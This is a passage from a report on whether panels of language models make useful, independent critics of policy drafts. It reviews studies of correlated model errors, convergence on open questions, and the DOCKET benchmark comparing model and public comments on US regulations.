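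Repeated answers from a single model had a median correlation of 1.00, and a vote among three of them barely reduced the losses from wrong verdicts.

### Finding faults follows a different rule

When critics search a draft for faults, only one of them needs to find a given fault, provided that the judge takes the objection seriously. This differs from averaging or voting, which combine several answers to one question. The benefit of using several critics therefore depends on how often they all miss the same fault.

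If each critic misses 30% of faults and the misses are independent, three critics all miss a given fault with probability $0.3^3$, or 2.7%. Now suppose that 20% of faults lie in a shared blind spot, where no critic notices anything, and that each critic's overall miss rate is still 30%. On the other 80% of faults, the miss rate $q$ must satisfy

$$0.2 + 0.8q = 0.3,$$

so $q = 0.125$. The chance that all $n$ critics miss a fault is then $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125^n$.

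| Critics | Faults everyone misses, independent critics | Faults everyone misses, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% |

Each critic is equally good in both columns, so a drafter who tested them one at a time would see no difference. With the blind spot, the second critic is useful, the third adds about one percentage point, and the rest add almost nothing. A single critic that missed only 10% of faults would do better than any number of critics that share the blind spot.

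In the water plan, the blind spot might be a town upstream that intends to take more water from the same river. Five critics could check the demand forecast, the arithmetic and the housing figures without asking about the town. The judge would then have no objection about the town to rule on, and the council would see a plan that had passed five reviews.

More critics do help if the blind spot is only partial. Suppose each critic has an independent one-in-ten chance of noticing a fault in the blind spot, and again misses 30% of faults overall. Three critics then all miss about 15% of faults, ten miss 7%, and twenty miss 2.4%. But twenty critics also produce twenty sets of false alarms, and copies of one model might not notice faults independently. A drafter cannot easily tell from the measured correlations between pairs of models which kind of blind spot a panel has, because a few pairs can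 have much the same correlations in either case.

### A test with planted errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on finding faults. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 documents in Korean (code, technical tutorials and scripts for talks) and planted five errors in each. Song then gave the documents to fresh sessions of the same model and to models from other developers.

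In the main comparison, one Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two Claude reviews together found 64 (42.7%), as many as one GPT-5.4 review found alone.

Given that last figure, GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. In the documents where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of the 145 errors and one review from each model found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The Claude reviews also varied, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors in three runs, and the main comparison used the best run. In that run, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, but the program that matched reviews to the planted errors relied partly on Korean keywords, so it may have missed some errors that Claude found. The result supports using a second model that is at least as able as the first,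 but it's weak evidence that using different models is valuable in itself.

The overlap between two critics' reviews can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many of the next catch have marks. Claude found 35 of the 64 errors that GPT-5.4 found, or 55%. If the two were independent, Claude should have found about 55% of all the errors, which implies a total of 102, with 17 missed by both. In fact, they both missed 65. The estimate was too low because the critics tended to find the same errors, probably the easier ones.

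Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers at two universities worked from one specification. Their versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. In a million tests, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, against 115 expected by chance.

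Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Critics could likewise all misread an unclear sentence in a plan, even if they were trained differently. Voting still helped a good deal. The average number of failures in a million cases fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote of three. Although the programs' errors were correlated, the other two could often outvote one that failed.

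### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so agreement alone is weak evidence of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. It uses public test results for 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and for 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a similar project at Stanford.

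On the Hugging Face questions, pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42.3% of the time. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 12.7% of the time. On Helm, the figures were 60% and 33%. Almost every pair agreed more often than chance, including pairs from unrelated developers.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each feature of a pair of models contributed to agreement on errors, holding the others fixed. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an underlying architecture raised it by 7.6. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 5 points more often than two average models. On Helm, that difference in accuracy raised agreement by about 13.5 points, and sharing a developer raised it by 2.2.

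A drafter who chooses critics from three companies therefore removes only part of the similarity, and choosing the best model from each may put some of it back. Kohli found the same thing on a small scale. The three pairs of models with the most closely correlated errors each combined models from different developers, and a panel with only the best model from each developer had an effective number of 1.93, lower than the full panel's.

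A third dataset comes closer to a policy judgement. Twenty models rated how well the CV matched the job description in 1,800 pairings, and Kim and colleagues compared a subset of the ratings with their own. For a typical pair of models from different developers, the differences between each model's ratings and the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, because if a person rated a candidate unusually harshly, every model would appear too generous.

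Goel and colleagues, whose work on judges favouring similar models came up earlier, built a measure that uses all the questions and subtracts the agreement that two models' accuracy would produce anyway:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average probability that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probability each model assigns to every option. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the probability that two independent models would choose the same option if they were as accurate as these two and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. The measure is 0 if the models are no more alike than independent ones and 1 if they are identical.

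Suppose two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions. By chance, they would both be right on 81% and make the same mistake on another 0.3%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.813. If they agree on 90% of the questions, $\kappa_p$ is 0.46. Two models that are each right half the time would agree by chance on 33% of questions, so if they also agree on 90%, their $\kappa_p$ is 0.85.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 open-weight models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This trend appeared on two sets of difficult questions and within individual subjects, and it was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, the kind a drafter would use. Question difficulty seemed to explain little of the trend.

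The comparison covers only models available in early 2025. It shows that better models were more alike, but not that each new generation must be more alike than the last. If the trend has continued, today's strongest critics share a larger fraction of their errors than the critics in most of these experiments did. They also make far fewer errors. A drafter should still prefer strong critics to weak ones for checking a plan, but should give their agreement less weight.

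### The right answer that a vote discards

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) shows how shared errors affect a large panel of models. In October 2026, the study tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options and one right answer. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and specialist lawyers checked them.

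A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Manrique and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the 87%. They may have taken the share of wrong answers that fell on the most popular wrong option. On that measure, two models guessing at random among three wrong options would score 67% on average, and a question that only one model missed would score 100%. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese, uses that calculation and reports between 53% and 65%. The Colombian figure probably reflects a strong tendency to choose the same tempting wrong option, but comparing it with the 33% expected from a single random guess exaggerates the effect.

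Other tests show a similar gap between the best model, the vote and the combined panel. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) compared seven models on 555 general questions with four options. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.285, which made the seven equivalent to 2.58 independent models. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Models | Best model | Vote | At least one model right |
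|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | 15 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 98.4 |
| General questions (Nee and colleagues) | 7 | 95.3 | 88.6 | 99.8 |
| Sentence pairs (Kohli) | 9 | 71.8 | 72.0 | 94.9 |

Random guessing would do slightly better than the 15 models in the last column, since at least one of 15 people choosing at random among four options would be right on 98.7% of questions. Manrique and colleagues write that the panel collectively "knows" the answer, but the presence of a right answer doesn't show that anybody could have picked it out. Likewise, a large enough panel of critics will almost always include one who makes the right objection, among many wrong ones.

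The vote beat the 15 models' average of 74.6% by nearly ten points, but it lost to the best model because the weaker models each had a full vote and tended to make the same mistakes. Voting therefore helps a drafter who doesn't know which model is best, but a drafter who does know will usually do better using that model alone. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) audited 30 models and formed every possible panel of three. In all 4,060 panels, at least one of the other two models was right on some question that the best one missed, yet the vote beat the best member in only 10% of them. The share was 19% when half of the questions were used to pick the best model and the other half to test it.

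Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability must come from better models or from giving them sources, since no rule can recover the right answer from the votes alone. Nee and colleagues weighted each model's vote by its past accuracy in the subject and scored 96.2%, against 95.3% for their best model and 88.6% for an unweighted vote. Their method needs earlier questions with known answers, however, which a drafter doesn't have for predictions about pensions in 2050.

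### What to do with an objection that only one critic raises

Counting critics is a poor way to choose among objections to a policy draft, because an objection, unlike a vote for option C in a multiple-choice test, gives the judge something to check. If the drafter of the water plan acted only on objections from at least three of the five critics, the double-counted leak repairs would stay in the plan when only one critic noticed them, even though the judge could easily confirm the mistake.

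An objection is somewhat less credible when only one critic raises it. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) examined 686 two-to-one splits in debates among three models and found that the model in the minority was right in 25.5% of them. That rate is too low for a drafter to accept a lone objection on trust, but high enough to make it worth reading. If about one in four is sound, a check is worthwhile whenever missing a real fault would be more than four times as bad as spending the effort to check. That is easily true of a fault that could lose the city its reservoir site, but not of a quibble about headings.

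Li and Hai tested this reasoning on their approve-or-reject votes. They changed the number of approvals an item needed according to how harmful it was to accept a bad item or reject a good one. This reduced losses by about 13% compared with a simple majority, and allowing for shared errors as well brought the total reduction to 15.7%. Most of the gain came from considering which mistake would be worse, which a drafter can do without measuring correlations. For example, a plan that would commit a city for decades might need every critic's approval, so that one objection sends it to the judge.

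Agreement among critics deserves less weight than their number suggests when they tend to make the same errors. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers that are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, all 14 are wrong together about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between their hidden scores, it happens about once in 67 questions. So even if 14 critics all approve the demand forecast, the judge should still ask what the forecast is based on.

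### Why exam results may not carry over to open analysis

Most of these measurements come from questions with one right answer and a short list of wrong ones. Examiners write wrong options to be tempting, which helps explain why models fall for the same one. A critic reading a strategy has no list of options. Two critics might overlook the same assumption in reviews that share almost no wording, or reach the same wrong conclusion for different reasons that a judge could usefully compare. The 60% and 87% figures therefore can't be turned into a rate at which critics miss the same faults in a strategy.

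Some shared errors also come from flaws in the test. Among the ten hardest questions on Colombian law, two asked about a particular resolution that the models had not received, and another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Several models failing such a question is not evidence that they share a blind spot. The problem would be worse for policy questions, where the answer key would contain the examiners' own views.

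Manrique and colleagues also asked the models 737 questions that required written answers. No model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness, and the models ranked in almost the same order as on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers did not measure whether the models made the same mistakes in their written answers, which is what a drafter would most like to know.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that models assessing papers on microbes and cancer tended to name similar limitations to one another, while specialists generally named different ones that complemented each other. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that every model listed poor writing as a weakness of research papers less often than human reviewers did, by 5 to 12 percentage points. That looks like a shared blind spot, though human reviewers may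 complain about writing more than it deserves.

A drafter can also plant known errors in a copy of the plan, as Song did, to see which ones every critic misses. This works for sums, dates and contradictions. It cannot reveal a fault that the person planting the errors would never have thought of, so if nobody in the city's planning office has considered the town upstream, none of the planted errors will involve it.

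## Whether different models frame open questions alike

A model can only criticize the problems it notices in a draft. For example, if critics treat the water plan purely as a forecast of the city's own demand, nothing in that framing leads them to consider the town upstream. Exam questions show little about how models frame an issue, so researchers have also compared models on open questions, which have many good answers.

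Two reviews can be alike in their wording, ideas or priorities. One critic might write that the fall in demand looks optimistic, and another that households may save less water than the plan assumes. They make the same point in different words. Two critics might also be able to raise the same ten objections and agree on which three matter most. Since drafters usually ask for the main faults, both critics may leave out the other seven. Most research measures similarity of wording or ideas, and much less measures similarity of priorities.

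### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence that models converge on open questions comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as requests for thesis ideas or jokes about electric cars, and tested models on 100 of them. For 89 of these, most human annotators agreed that the request allowed several equally valid answers. In the main test, 25 models each answered all 100 requests 50 times.

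To compare the answers, Jiang and colleagues used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The similarity of two lists $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing to do with each other.

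Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.81. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some of the wording also matched, as when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to describe a range of phone cases. Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to each request. These came from about eight different models on average, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if every model had its own distinct style.

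Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. The plotted answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They concluded that different models independently arrive at similar ideas, and warned that combining several models may not produce real diversity. That warning applies to a panel of critics, although few of the requests resemble a policy question. Creative writing made up 58% of the full collection, while questions about values and about controversies each made up little more than 2%.

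### One river and a long tail

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, checked the time example using 750 answers from 15 newer models and the answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared. They had a language model read each answer and record what it compared time to, rather than relying on embeddings. In the new answers, 80.5% mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver, which was less common than a sculptor or a pickpocket. (Some answers offered several metaphors.) In the shared answers, 90.2% mentioned a river and 3.3% something to do with weaving. The answers therefore had one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rare ones, not two clusters.

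The difference matters because ideas that models already produce occasionally may be easy to bring out, and Schaeffer and colleagues did raise measured diversity by rewording the request. But much of the tail came from 132 answers, most of them from five models, that listed several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, 85.1% chose the river, and 26 of the 37 comparisons disappeared. A drafter who asks each critic for its single main objection may likewise get the same one from nearly everyone. Other questions might produce a wider spread, since time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

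Schaeffer and colleagues also criticize the comparison with unrelated requests. Two sensible answers to the same request share a subject, a vocabulary and often a length, so they will look more alike than answers to unrelated requests, such as a blurb for an invented religion and an essay on oxygen. They instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Depending on how they grouped the answers by idea, 20% or 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, a threshold Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence.

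In the original data, 61.2% of pairs passed that threshold, which is still two to three times as many, so some real repetition survives the stricter test. However, the 61.2% comes from Jiang and colleagues' test of single models repeating themselves, so the remaining gap is weak evidence about critics from different developers. The 50 most similar answers came from eight models, which is also less striking than it first appears. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the answers would come from about 22 models even if the models were interchangeable.

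People's judgments of similarity differ somewhat from embedding scores. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning and in form. Embedding similarity correlated with the meaning ratings at 0.42, compared with 0.61 for a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence. One pair scored 0.85 on embedding similarity, but raters gave it three out of five for meaning and one out of five for form. Embeddings seem to capture the topic of an answer better than the points it makes.

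Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 recent models on 25 measures. For each measure they took the average distance $D$ between two answers from the same model, between answers from different models, and between answers drawn at random from the whole collection, and calculated

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{within}}}.$$

An $N$ of 1 means that answers from two models are no further apart than two answers from one model, and an $N$ of 0 means that they are as far apart as random answers. Measured with embeddings, the distance was 0.895 between random answers, 0.176 between answers from two models and 0.101 between answers from one model, so $N$ was 0.905. A measure of shared word sequences gave an $N$ of only 0.341. Qiu and colleagues describe this as the models saying similar things in different words.

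The random answers mostly respond to different requests, so $N$ has some of the weakness that Schaeffer and colleagues found in the original study. The distances are easier to interpret. On the sentence-by-sentence method, two answers from one model were 0.263 apart on average, and two from different models were 0.321 apart. By that measure, asking a second model gives a drafter an answer about a fifth further from the first answer than asking the same model again would.

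### What a proper baseline needs

None of these figures include a comparison with people. The river metaphor goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so models that keep using it may have narrowed human expression or may reflect it. Nobody can tell which without knowing how many people would write about a river.

A proper baseline for similarity between models is a group of people who answer the same question under the same instructions, without help from AI, and whose answers are compared using the same calculation. Researchers should compare one answer per person with one answer per model, because 50 answers from one model would mix how much it repeats itself with how much it resembles other models. They also need a measure of similarity that agrees with human judgement. For a policy draft, the baseline should consist of the officials, specialists and residents who would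 otherwise review it.

Suppose two models' reviews of the water plan share 60% of their objections. If the reviews of two experienced planners share 20%, a second model is a poor substitute for a second planner. But if the planners' reviews share 55%, perhaps because the plan has a few glaring faults, the models' reviews overlap mostly because of the plan itself.

Human baselines are becoming harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people to answer three of the requests but left out the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Other researchers have used older human answers or people's behaviour outside any experiment. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett found models' answers to standard creativity tests much more alike than people's, even after allowing for how the answers were structured.

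### One-word answers

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids the problem with embeddings by asking models for a single word and checking whether the words match. It gave 105 models from more than twenty laboratories 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers about trees, and hammer made up 95% of those about tools. Asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. For 28 of the 96 requests, one answer made up at least 80% of the responses.

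For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with people by using older psychological studies in which people listed members of a category, and counting the first thing each person named. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. When people listed trees, 31% named an oak first. If three people and three models chosen at random each name a tree, the chance that all three name an oak is about 3% for the people and 86% for the models.

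The models' answers were still concentrated when each model had only one vote. In the 14 categories with full human data, their answers were as varied as 2.2 equally common answers, against 8.9 for people. Models that avoided the favourite also tended to choose the same alternative. Among condiment answers other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. If a drafter asks critics to leave out the obvious objection, the critics may all raise the next most obvious one.

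The human answers came from American undergraduates in about 2004, which probably makes people look more uniform than they are. This shows in the one large exception in the comparison, where 66% of the students named the United States when asked for a country, while the models spread their answers across Japan, France, Canada and others. People who share a background also give similar answers, so planners from one office could agree for that reason.

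Naming a tree requires no argument, and Parikh notes that the census doesn't cover the structure of longer texts. A model that always answers "oak" when asked to name a tree could still raise an unusual objection to a pension plan.

### Arguments about public questions

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of ideas on public questions. The study used 195 New York Times debates, in which invited writers answered a question in short essays, and 61 Boston Review forums, which had longer replies. Models from five developers wrote essays on the same questions. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments substantially overlapped. Its judgements of overlap matched those of human annotators in 93% of the pairs they checked.

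In the newspaper debates, 65.3% of people's main arguments were unique, meaning that no other person in the sample made much the same one, compared with 3.4% of models' arguments. In the longer essays, the figures were 78.6% for people and 18.4% for models. One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued for keeping the habits that prevent disease and dropping the rest, as did two of the nine human writers. Other writers discussed religious purification, the history of advertising and cultures that define cleanliness differently.

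Most of the models' arguments were reasonable, and in the newspaper debates 77% of them overlapped with something a person had written. The models missed the unusual arguments that only one writer thought of, which would include an objection about the town upstream. Even when people and models made the same main argument, 41.0% of the people's supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. People more often cited a particular case, such as the flooding from Hurricane Sandy, while models referred to research in general. A particular case is also more useful to a judge, who can look it up.

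The gap is probably smaller than these percentages suggest. Editors often invite contributors to a debate because they expect them to disagree, so their essays were likely more varied than ordinary reviewers' essays would be. The researchers also reduced several essays from each model to one representative argument, which may have removed the model's more unusual answers, but they counted every person's argument. Some of the older debates may have been in the models' training data, but the gap was still wide in the six most recent forums, at 84.0% against 35.6%.

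A model acting as judge could narrow the range further. Kim, Chang and colleagues tried six automatic evaluators, and all of them tended to prefer essays with common arguments to essays with unique ones, in 59 to 75% of debates. This preference isn't necessarily a mistake, since common arguments may be common because they are good. Even so, critics would seldom raise an unusual objection, and the judge would tend to mark it down when they did.

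### Which sentences matter

Two people can accept every sentence of a report and still disagree about which ones are important. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) measured agreement about importance using 2,523 sets of highlights on 120 web documents, taken from a website where people highlight passages for their own purposes. Eighteen models from 11 companies ranked every sentence in the same documents by importance, and the researchers kept each model's top fifth.

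Counting shared sentences would exaggerate agreement. Readers and models both favour certain parts of a document, and longer sentences are easier to pick, so two selections can overlap without any common view of the content. Nakayashiki and Watanabe therefore worked out how much two selections would overlap if each sentence were swapped at random for another of similar position and length. If $A$ and $B$ are the two selections, $A'$ and $B'$ their shuffled versions and $b$ the number of sentences in each, the agreement that remains is

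$$\text{excess}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B| - \mathbb{E}\,|A' \cap B'|}{b}.$$

Random selections scored almost exactly zero, as expected. Pairs of older programs that choose sentences by fixed rules also scored about zero, so two methods don't agree just because both are automatic.

In a document of typical length (70 sentences), each side chose 14. The table compares two readers with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, models from rival developers.

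| | Sentences in common | Expected from position and length | Beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 2.8 |

These two models are an unusually close pair. Across all 153 pairs of models, the median excess was +0.093, or about 1.3 shared sentences beyond chance, compared with +0.040, or about 0.6 sentences, for pairs of readers. Pairs of the smallest models typically reached +0.041, about the same as pairs of readers. No model agreed with readers significantly more than readers agreed with one another.

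The comparison counts each model's 14 most important sentences, but a random 14 from a reader who highlighted 21. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe put GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 through the readers' procedure, the two models' agreement fell from +0.203 to +0.122, which halved the gap with readers. They did not report the same correction for the median pair. If that pair lost the same share of its agreement, it would fall to about +0.056, slightly above the readers' +0.040. The strongest models agree more than readers do about what matters, but the typical pair may agree only slightly more.

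The models were also given a task, while the readers were not. Two people told to rank sentences by importance might agree more than two people highlighting whatever they wanted to remember. Nakayashiki and Watanabe couldn't instruct the readers afterwards, but they did vary the models' instructions. A model kept 91% of its agreement with its own earlier choices when they reworded the request, but 39% when they asked it to predict what a reader would highlight. Part of that drop may come from the model doing the new task badly. Even so, the purpose a drafter gives a critic probably affects what the critic notices more than the exact wording does.

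Nakayashiki and Watanabe work for Glasp, which runs a highlighting website and has an interest in showing that its users notice things models don't. But they published their predictions in advance and reported the ones that failed. Their readers were a selected group, since only about a fifth of the sets contained enough highlights for the main comparison.

### Whether models are becoming more alike

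In the highlighting study, pairs of models from 2024 had a median agreement of +0.056, and pairs from 2026 had +0.178. Agreement between models and readers also rose, from +0.013 to +0.037, so the newer models' choices were closer to people's and much closer to one another's. But the 2024 group had none of the largest models and was mostly open-weight, while the 2026 group was mostly closed and half large. The rise may therefore come from model size rather than release date. Four OpenAI models released after the main analysis showed no trend among themselves, but they came out only months apart.

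Embedding distances also suggest that models are converging. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. In a test of thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance between answers from different developers' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On 100 ordinary open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

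Qiu and colleagues found the same fall in embedding distance, 10% between 2024 and 2026, for fifteen models from five families. On their sentence-by-sentence measure, however, the distance between families rose by 9.6%. Models' own answers also became more repetitive on most measures. These results suggest that newer models settle on the same general topics but make somewhat different points about them. The models tested were fairly small, and larger ones may behave differently.

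Parikh's results on one-word answers don't settle whether models are becoming more alike either. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved towards the common answer over successive releases, but some recent Claude models moved away from it. Once Parikh separated small models from large ones, there was no clear trend across developers. The evidence that today's models are more alike than people is therefore better than the evidence that this difference is growing. A drafter choosing critics this year can act on the difference without knowing whether it is growing, but a government planning to use such panels for decades would want to measure it again with each generation of models.

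### The comparison a drafter needs

The three direct comparisons with people, on words, arguments and important sentences, all found that strong models were more alike than the people were. The human groups were a narrow group of undergraduates, invited essayists, and readers given no instructions, so the flaws in the comparisons don't all bias the result in the same direction. The finding is therefore fairly secure, but the size of the difference depends so much on the people and the task that none of the percentages can be applied to a panel of policy critics.

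None of the three studies involved criticising a draft. In the debates and the census, models started from a bare question, whereas a critic starts from a draft that already frames the problem. That draft might lead human reviewers to the same objections too, which would shrink the gap, or it might influence the models more strongly, which would widen it. The models also worked almost entirely from memory or the text they were given. A critic that could search public records might find the upstream town's application to take more water, even if it would never have thought of the town unprompted. *DOCKET* (2026) is closer to a policy review. It compares models' comments on proposed American regulations with people's, and finds larger differences in the points made than in framing or style.

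Agreement between critics on what to include is also only indirect evidence about what they leave out. Two models that give the same five objections might have picked them from a longer list that both could provide if asked, or they might miss the other objections entirely. A drafter can easily test this by asking each critic for every objection it can find and checking whether the longer lists contain new considerations or only more versions of the same ones.

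The city could run the missing comparison on its own plan. It would give the draft to six models and to six planners from elsewhere, including one from a town that draws water from the same river. The planners would work without AI, and all twelve reviewers would have the same instructions and length limit. Somebody who doesn't know which reviews came from models would group the objections that make the same point. The useful number is how many sound objections at least one planner raised and no model did.

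## What models raise and omit when they comment on real policy

Before a US federal agency adopts a regulation, it usually has to publish a draft and let anybody object. *DOCKET*, which researchers at Stanford and two other universities released in November 2026, uses these human objections to test which points language models raise and which they leave out.

### How American agencies invite comments

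The agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice must describe the proposed rule and the legal authority behind it, according to *IIB014 Rulemaking*, a guide from ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Anyone can then send in "data, views, or arguments", in the words of the 1946 law that governs the process. That law sets no fixed comment period, but an executive order recommends at least 60 days, according to the *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme.

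The agency must answer the substantive comments, usually in the text that accompanies the final rule. It does not simply count how many people were for and against, according to the Federal Register's *new submit a formal comment feature* (2014). In effect, the agency both drafts the rule and judges the comments on it, but unlike the British ministry in the probation case, it has a duty to reply.

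Comments can change rules. When the aviation regulator proposed to restrict a block of airspace, one commenter pointed out that the area would be in use on fewer than 36 days a year, and the final rule capped its use at 36 days a year. *DOCKET* examines 1,000 cases in which a comment matched a provision that the agency had changed or added. The final text used the comment's wording in 10.8% of the changed provisions and 26% of the new ones.

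Their full collection holds 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. Many came from organised campaigns, including about 98,000 near-identical letters about national monuments, and the researchers counted each batch of such letters once. They also sorted commenters by type. Industry wrote most often about costs (63% of its claims), law firms about legal authority (67%), advocacy groups about the environment (44%) and unions about safety (39%). No single group raised the whole range of concerns, so a model standing in for the public has to cover the concerns of several very different groups.

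### How the test worked

The researchers chose 558 rulemakings of moderate size, each with at least a few comments that addressed specific provisions. A provision is a single obligation, ban, permission, condition or exception. Language models split each proposed rule into provisions and each comment into claims, short statements such as "a 30-day deadline is too tight for small manufacturers."

Five models, listed in the table below, then wrote their own claims about each rule. The researchers describe the task as asking how the rule should change, but in the prompt they asked which comments members of the public were likely to submit. The task therefore tested prediction as well as criticism, and a model might have omitted a good objection because it predicted that nobody would raise it.

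For each claim a model wrote, a program found the three most similar human claims about the same rule. GPT-4o-mini then decided whether each of these made the same point, the opposite point, a related point or a different one. Only "same" counted as a match. Two scores follow:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{model claims that match a human claim}}{\text{all model claims}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{human claims that match a model claim}}{\text{all human claims}}.$$

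If a model writes 40 claims and 8 of them match claims that people made, its precision is 20%. If those 8 cover 20 of the people's 50 claims, its recall is 40%.

In a separate exercise, the models wrote full comments in paragraphs. Another model then extracted from them the types of argument (such as an appeal to what the legislature intended) and features of style (such as citing market trends). The table gives the percentages that matched.

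| Model | Model's claims that people also made | People's claims that the model also made | Model's types of argument that people also used | Model's features of style that people also used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.5 | 27.0 | 71.6 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.6 | 40.4 | 78.8 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5 | 18.1 | 37.8 | 81.9 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3 | 33.3 | 73.1 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 35.1 | 73.0 | 68.5 |

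The researchers conclude that models can sound like real commenters without making the same points. That is probably right, but the gap between the columns exaggerates the effect because the program compared each broad type of argument with all of the roughly 25 types that people had used on that rule, and each specific claim with only three others.

The limit of three human claims per model claim also lowers recall in the largest rulemakings. GPT-5-mini wrote about 47 claims per rule, which could match at most about 141 human claims. A typical rulemaking drew 48 human claims, but one drew 12,857.

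### What a claim that nobody else made is worth

Between 55% and 63% of the models' claims were on the same topic as a human claim but made a point that no commenter had made. Another 8% to 17% resembled nothing that people had written. A drafter looking for neglected options might want these claims, but the researchers did not judge their quality. The researchers present the benchmark as a description of what people said, without assuming that people were right.

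The low precision also lacks a human baseline, because the researchers do not report how often one person's claims match another's. In the newspaper debates of the previous section, only about a third of people's main arguments overlapped with anyone else's, so a single human commenter might not score far above 30% either.

The final rules offer a better test of whether a model's point has merit, because the data link each provision to its final version. If an agency later fixed a problem that a model had raised and no commenter had, the model's point was probably useful. The test would need rules from after the models' training, since a model might otherwise remember the outcome.

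Stronger models did not match more human claims. GPT-5, the most capable of the five models tested, had the lowest precision, perhaps because more specific claims are harder to match. The researchers ran this 2025 model at a low reasoning setting. The strongest models of late 2026 could well find better objections, but these results give little reason to expect that they would find the same ones as people.

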